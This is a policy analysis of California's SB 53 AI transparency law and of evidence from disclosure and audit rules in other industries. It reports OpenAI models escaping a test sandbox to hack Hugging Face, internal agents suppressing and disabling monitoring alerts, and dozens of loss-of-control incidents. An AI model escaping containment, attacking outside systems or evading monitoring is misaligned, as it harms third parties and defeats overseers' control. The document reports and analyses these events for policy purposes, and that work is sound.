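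Loss of control is a bigger gap. The Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment of that category, so OpenAI cannot refer readers to a rating under another name. The alignment section of the Astra card, which OpenAI could argue covers the same subject, discusses tests of the model's behavior, failures that remained and the limits of monitoring. It does not assign a tier, so readers cannot tell which safeguards OpenAI had committed to use.

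OpenAI might have assigned the tiers internally and decided not to publish them. If so, it would have kept its promise to do the assessments, and the dispute would be about whether it met SB 53's separate duty to summarize the results of catastrophic risk assessments in the transparency report. If it assigned no tiers, it seems to have departed from its own framework. The Attorney General would have a plausible case either way, at least for loss of control, which is one of the three kinds of incident in the act's definition of catastrophic risk.

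The company might also have done the work and omitted it by mistake. A court could then impose a small penalty, because the act ties the amount to the severity of the violation. At the maximum of $1 million each, violations for three models would cost $3 million.

In this case, disclosure worked as its supporters hoped, up to a point. OpenAI published a commitment, its later documents did not match, and an outside group noticed without access to confidential records. Journalists then obtained an answer from the company. But after the gap appeared in June, OpenAI released two more models without publishing tiers for them. A yearly auditor would probably have found the same gap and would have had to report it to someone. In Illinois, the report would be public.

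### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent cyberattacks and put the models in an isolated environment. The models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut it down and disclosed it on July 16, before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own testing. OpenAI announced its role on July 21.

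The public therefore learned of the attack from its victim. KQED reported that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack even to the state. According to KQED, a "critical safety incident" must involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the act excludes the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running. Nobody has reported an injury from the attack, or damage close to $1 billion, so those parts of the definition do not seem to apply.

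KQED's second reason is less certain. The act also covers a model's deception of its developer if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk, except in tests designed to provoke it. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking and did not ask the models to leave the isolated environment or attack another company, so the exception might not have applied.

A prosecutor would still have to show deception, and breaking through a control is not the same as deceiving the people who operate it. On the known facts, OpenAI probably did not have to report the attack, but the question is closer than it appears from the coverage.

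A later discovery looks more like a reportable incident. In early October, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Because the agents were in internal use, they were presumably not in a test designed to provoke deception. Only OpenAI and perhaps the state have the details needed to judge whether the agents' behavior was deceptive and whether it raised the risk of a catastrophe enough to be reportable.

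Even if the act had required a report on the Hugging Face attack, the report would have gone to the state, not the public, so Californians could not have relied on the act to learn about the attack.

KQED reported in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed failures to contain a model. Others may also have had such failures without disclosing them. If a disclosure law doesn't cover these failures, companies that admit them may look worse than companies that say nothing. That gives every developer a reason to stay quiet unless a victim is likely to disclose the failure first.

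State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered the law strong but thought the work was unfinished. By September, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) had reported that Wiener called it a mistake that the law had not covered the attack.

### Who investigated the attack

On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report on the attack. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy, published reports the same day, according to Fortune. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack. The reports were unusually informative, and two of them came from outside the company responsible.

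SB 53 does not require developers to let outsiders investigate incidents, so it did not require either report. The Attorney General announced his formal investigation only in September, after both reports had appeared. OpenAI's cooperation with METR and Redwood therefore seems to have been voluntary. Another developer could refuse to cooperate after a similar attack without violating the act.

Voluntary investigations also benefit the company that permits them. OpenAI has since cited the independent reports as evidence of an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem. METR needs OpenAI's cooperation to keep testing the company's models before release, so it is less independent than a court or prosecutor. This does not mean its findings were wrong. The figure of about 700 agents reflects poorly on OpenAI and also appears in the state's later complaint against the company.

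The state had stronger means of getting information. At the end of September, Attorney General Rob Bonta served an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at the company. The California Attorney General's Office's announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), also described continuing work to monitor the AI industry's compliance with California law. In February, Bonta had told Reuters that he was building an AI accountability program (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). The size of that program matters because SB 53 gives the Attorney General, who enforces it, no staff of inspectors.

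### The state's lawsuit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. In his office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he accused the company of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable".

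The suit makes two claims, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The first is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms or endangers a considerable number of people. The state can base an Unfair Competition Law claim on breaches of other laws, so a violation of SB 53 could in principle support the first claim, but none of the press accounts of the complaint mentions such a violation.

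Bonta has not explained why he chose these laws, but SB 53 would have been a poor fit. Its ban on misleading statements mainly concerns catastrophic risk and excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith. Its incident-reporting duty probably did not cover the attack. Lecher (2026) reported in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* that Bonta wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI operates, but the act offers only civil penalties.

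The fines in this suit could be smaller than those under SB 53. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the fines would total $400,000. The court might count violations differently, for example by the number of misleading statements. The state is also seeking any profits OpenAI made through the alleged misconduct, which could far exceed the fines.

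OpenAI gave the figure of 80 incidents to an investigating prosecutor, and it became public through the complaint, which illustrates the limits of public disclosure. These were cases that OpenAI itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, so most may have been minor. But CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Bonta calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, a month before that attack.

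Bonta says that OpenAI has not answered detailed questions about the other incidents, so their full extent is unknown. OpenAI denies stonewalling. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports the company's statement that it had briefed his office several times and had found no other incident as severe. The company also said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That objection may be partly fair, since Anthropic has also disclosed containment failures, but it does not address whether OpenAI's precautions were adequate.

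No court has ruled on any of these allegations. The lawsuit shows only that California can pursue a frontier developer without SB 53, not that SB 53 deters anyone. As of mid-November, no reported case had tested the act's penalties or the Midas Project's claims.

Others are acting without waiting for the Attorney General. On November 12, a coalition of online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Private groups cannot seek SB 53's penalties, so such a suit must rely on other law. Fifteen other states have told OpenAI to preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack, Myrow reported, and the Federal Trade Commission is investigating the industry.

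California's suit may reveal more about OpenAI's testing than the company's transparency reports have. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could order better monitoring of AI agents, and that the exchange of evidence before trial could produce a fuller account of what happened. That evidence may stay private if the two sides settle first.

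## What disclosure and audit rules did in other industries

SB 53 is too new and covers too few companies for researchers to measure whether it has made AI models safer. The Working Group's tobacco and energy cases do not supply that evidence, but economists have measured the effects of disclosure and audit rules on factories, mines, water utilities and restaurants.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

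The strongest of these studies, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), is a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, the state required factories with a high potential for pollution to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. The researchers worked with the regulator to change these rules for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, and left the rest under the existing system.

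That system had several safeguards. The regulator certified audit teams, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. But the plants chose and paid their auditors. They paid about $480 on average, well below the estimated cost of taking and analyzing the samples, which suggests that auditors often did not take them all.

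Duflo and colleagues sent staff from engineering colleges to repeat the auditors' measurements. Under the existing system, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For particles in factory smoke, auditors reported 93% of plants as compliant, but 59% were over the limit when the college staff measured them. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings were just under the limit, where a plant would pass without attracting attention.

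The new rules made four changes:

| Change | How it worked | What it was meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The researchers chose each plant's auditor | Plants shopping for a lenient auditor |
| Central payment | Auditors received a flat fee of about $900 from a common fund | Fees that depended on the result or were too low to cover the work |
| Back-checks | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, typically within two weeks | Invented or altered readings |
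| Pay for accuracy | In the second year, auditors earned between about $700 and $1,050, depending on how closely they matched the back-checks | Careless measurement |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement came from the auditors' incentives rather than from better auditors joining the experiment.

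The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations below the comparison group's, a modest reduction relative to the differences among plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group inflate the estimate, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

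Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. This is probably because the dirtiest plants had the most to fear from an accurate audit. The regulator seldom threatened to close plants that were slightly over a limit, but when plants were at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or ordered their power cut off in over 70% of cases.

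Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomize its timing. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Auditors could keep the higher fee without reporting accurately if no one back-checked their work. Lenient auditors would still attract more clients without random assignment, even if back-checks sometimes caught them.

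The experiment compared two kinds of audit, so it cannot show how either compares with no audit. The old kind probably achieved little, since the regulator considered the reports too inaccurate to use for enforcement and barely reviewed them. The new kind might have worked less well over a longer period, for example if the engineering colleges had begun to collude with auditors. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300, and warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions.

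### Mine-safety records in financial reports

The best evidence for disclosure comes from American mining. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires mining companies that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include their safety records in their financial reports. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that the SEC's rules require companies to list violations for each mine and disclose their total penalties, including those they are contesting.

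Because these records were already public elsewhere, Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016) could study what happened when companies had to repeat the information where investors would see it. They compared mines whose owners report to the SEC with mines whose owners do not.

Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* summarizes Christensen and colleagues' results for 151 SEC-registered mine owners. Safety citations per hour of inspection at their mines fell by about 11% relative to other mines, and injuries fell by 13%. In another version of the study, both reductions were about 11%. Productivity also declined, perhaps because mines slowed work to make it safer.

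Investors seem to have provided some of the pressure. *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, an earlier version of the study, found that companies lost an average of 0.39% of their market value when they disclosed an imminent danger order, which inspectors issue when they find an immediate threat to miners. For a company worth $1 billion, that is a loss of $3.9 million.

The comparison with other mines accounts for changes that affected the whole industry, such as a fall in demand for coal, but it does not fully rule out changes that mainly affected companies reporting to the SEC. Citations could also have fallen because inspectors became more lenient, so the fall in injuries is more convincing.

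### Drinking-water reports to customers

The 1996 amendments to the federal Safe Drinking Water Act required water suppliers to send customers a yearly report on contaminants and any violations of drinking-water standards. *The impacts of the "right to know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) studied 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. It found that larger utilities, which had to mail the report directly to customers, reduced total violations by 30% to 44%. Severe health violations fell by 40% to 57%, according to the Transparency Policy Project, a research group that studies disclosure laws.

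One state might be unusual, so the same two economists and a colleague later examined national data from 1990 to 2001. Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, again found that the requirement reduced violations. They also checked whether utilities had fixed the violations customers would notice most and neglected other standards, but found no evidence of this.

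These results are surprising because most households cannot choose another water supplier. Customers could still complain to the utility or to local politicians, and managers may have wanted to avoid the embarrassment of mailing out bad news. The studies do not establish which of these mattered. Baker and colleagues found no difference in utilities' responses by customer demographics or politics, which gives little support to the idea that particular groups of customers applied the pressure.

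Utilities generally take the water samples themselves, so fewer recorded violations may overstate how much the water improved. The Transparency Policy Project notes that a 2011 federal report was less optimistic about the requirement, and that utilities' yearly reports had improved little in scope, quality or use.

### Restaurant grades and the disputed health effect

Los Angeles County began giving restaurants hygiene grades in January 1998, two months after a television report showed hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. Restaurants had to display the grade in their windows once their city adopted the rule. Inspectors had visited restaurants for years, but customers had not seen the results as posted grades.

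In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie studied inspections and sales at 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. They found that the introduction of letter grades raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the grades, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than those with a B.

Higher scores could have meant that inspectors had become more lenient, so Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital admissions across California. They concluded that the grades reduced hospitalizations for foodborne illness by 20%. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grading after the study appeared, and officials or commentators cited the finding in 61% of the debates that later researchers identified.

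*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) disputed Jin and Leslie's finding. Jin and Leslie's hospital data began in 1995, just after the largest salmonella outbreak recorded in California had peaked in the south of the state. The main source seems to have been a single large egg ranch. As the outbreak subsided, illness fell throughout the region, including in counties that had not changed their grading rules. In neighboring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants, salmonella cases fell by 41% in 1998, compared with 20% in Los Angeles.

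Ho and colleagues then applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998, and found about the same "effect". The method had also assumed that foodborne illnesses and other digestive disorders followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, although foodborne illnesses were falling and the other disorders were rising. When Ho and colleagues corrected this and used the rest of Southern California as the comparison, the effect in Los Angeles disappeared.

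The result depends somewhat on the comparison. A smaller effect remained after the correction when the comparison was with the rest of California and used the original list of diseases. It disappeared when Ho and colleagues added campylobacter, another common cause of food poisoning.

Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) report in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* that Jin and Leslie, in reply to their criticism, agreed that the corrected method was "more trustworthy" but suggested that the grades in Los Angeles might have improved hygiene in neighboring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho answered that a local rule was unlikely to produce an equally large and immediate improvement across ten counties, and that such spillovers would also undermine the original study. The outbreak is the better explanation. This removes the main evidence for a health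 benefit in Los Angeles but does not prove that there was none.

Evidence from New York City is more favorable. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) describes a study by Melanie Firestone and Craig Hedberg. They found salmonella infections fell 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state in the five years after grading began, compared with the five years before. But a city and the rest of its state can have different outbreaks, as the Los Angeles case showed.

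Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue, so those still stand. But without the hospital data, those findings are weaker evidence of real improvement, because inspectors can change how they grade. The Transparency Policy Project (2015) cites other work by Ho that found grade inflation in San Diego and very inconsistent grading among inspectors in New York.

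### When disclosure changes behavior

The restaurant dispute also affects the theory of disclosure, because Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil used the Los Angeles grades as a model for what they call "targeted transparency". As Ho and colleagues describe it, information should be simple and reach people when they are making the relevant decision. For example, a diner who sees a C in the window can decide to eat elsewhere.

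Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider are far more skeptical, calling mandated disclosure a "spectacular failure". The title of their 2014 book, *More Than You Wanted to Know*, suggests that it fails partly because people receive more information than they want or can use. Even they once accepted the restaurant grades as a success, though they later questioned the drop in illness. A 2014 review by George Loewenstein, Cass Sunstein and Russell Golman found little data showing that disclosure policies work.

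The mining and water studies complicate both views. Companies changed their behavior even though a table in a financial report and a yearly water report are less simple than a letter grade. In both cases, however, the government had set binding standards, and the studies measured what happened when companies had to publicize violations more widely. They are much weaker evidence about laws that let companies describe their safety work in their own terms.

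| Disclosure rule | Who established the facts | Common measure | Who could respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine-safety records | Federal inspectors | Violations of one federal law | Investors |
| Drinking-water reports | Utilities, by testing against federal limits | Violations of those limits | Customers, mostly by complaining |
| Restaurant grades | County inspectors | A letter grade | Diners |
| SB 53's transparency reports | The developer | None for outside evaluation or overall risk | Customers, journalists, investors and the Attorney General |

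Disclosures under SB 53 are hard to compare. Northfield, the hypothetical developer, might report that outsiders tested its model for 15 days, while a competitor reports that outsiders ran 200 tests. Readers could not tell which company had allowed closer scrutiny. The details that legislators cut from the July 2025 draft would have helped, but two developers could still have used different tests and different thresholds for danger.

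The act also does little to help outsiders check what developers disclose. Outsiders can catch contradictions between a developer's published documents, as the Midas Project did, but they can't tell if the developer quietly cut short a test it had promised. This limits the value of disclosure even if every reader pays close attention.

Readers of transparency reports also have less reason to act than diners do. A diner who avoids a dirty restaurant lowers her own risk of food poisoning, but a business that stops using Northfield's model does little to protect itself from a cyberattack that someone else carries out using that model. Investors may care more, because a catastrophe or a lawsuit could cost them money. But the mining study suggests that investors respond to specific bad news, such as an imminent danger order, and SB 53 gives them nothing similar for outside evaluations.

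Economic theory suggests another possible source of pressure. If customers can easily verify claims, the safest company has a reason to publish its record. The next safest then has a reason to publish too, to avoid being grouped with the worst, and eventually customers treat silence as a bad sign. Jin and Leslie's results partly fit this theory. Hygiene improved almost as much in cities where displaying the grade was optional as where it was compulsory, although restaurants in the optional cities may have expected the rule to change. The theory is less likely to hold for AI, because Northfield's customers cannot easily verify what it says about its testing.

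Disclosure can also encourage the wrong behavior. David Dranove and others, cited by Ho and colleagues, concluded that public report cards on heart surgery made society worse off because of how hospitals selected patients. In a 2005 Stanford Graduate School of Business article, Leslie warned that health insurers might similarly change their behavior to get the best grade, even if the criteria were poor. If SB 53 required a single safety score, Northfield could train its model for that test and neglect dangers the test did not measure.

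### What the Gujarat experiment implies for developer-paid audits

Under the Illinois act, developers will choose and pay their auditors, as plants did under Gujarat's old system. Illinois has rules against conflicts of interest, but Gujarat's old rules were stricter in some ways. They required certification and made plants change auditors after three years, yet false reporting was still common. The experiment gives strong reason to doubt that conflict-of-interest rules alone will keep audits honest.

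Illinois's audits will not necessarily be as bad as Gujarat's. Industrial plants in Gujarat could buy a cheap report from one of dozens of small audit firms, and only the plant and the regulator received it. Illinois will require developers to publish a redacted report, which journalists and rival experts can examine. An audit firm that missed an obvious breach at a famous AI company could lose business elsewhere.

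Duflo and colleagues agree that auditors have more reason to protect their reputations when only a few firms dominate the market. They add that recent American experience shows this incentive is not enough without oversight, citing problems with credit-rating agencies, which also depend on fees from the companies they rate.

States could copy some of Gujarat's changes fairly easily. An official could assign each developer an auditor from California's registry of AI auditors. New York already charges developers for its oversight office, and a state could collect audit fees in the same way. Auditors might need longer assignments than in Gujarat, because learning how a frontier developer works takes time. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for other complex audits.

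Back-checks would suit some parts of an AI audit better than others. A second auditor could read Northfield's test logs and confirm that testing lasted nine days. If the first auditor had reported 14 days, that would be good evidence that it was careless or dishonest. But if one team got the model to complete 17 cyberattack exercises and another got it to complete 23, both could be honest. Paying evaluators according to how closely they agreed might discourage a skilled team from reporting a danger that others had missed.

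Independent auditors would also need a regulator willing to act on their findings. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator cut off power or water to about 10% of the plants. The fines in California and Illinois are a much weaker threat to a developer that expects to earn billions from a model.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The studies of factories, water utilities and restaurants each covered hundreds or thousands of sites, whereas SB 53 applies to a small number of companies. If a state divided ten developers at random into two groups of five, a new chief executive at one company could affect the result more than the audit rule. Researchers would therefore have to rely on before-and-after comparisons, which other changes in the industry can distort.

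The harm that SB 53 is meant to prevent is also much rarer. Even food poisoning can be too rare to study easily. When Ho and colleagues planned an experiment on restaurant grades in Seattle and King County, they found that hospitalizations varied so much by chance that they would struggle to detect even a 20% drop. Five years without a catastrophe of the kind SB 53 covers would not show that the law had worked, because there might have been none without it.

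Researchers would therefore have to measure something that happens more often, such as broken safety promises, models escaping their test environments, or outsiders finding dangerous abilities that developers had missed. Each measure could be misleading. For example, a company that looked harder for escapes would probably find more.

Gujarat's auditors also had a fixed standard, a legal limit of 150 milligrams of particles per cubic meter of smoke, and two competent teams could measure the particles with the same equipment. Frontier AI has no agreed equivalent. Regulators can already check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but a limit on how dangerous a model may be would require agreement on which tests to use, how hard testers should try to draw out the model's abilities, and what result is acceptable.
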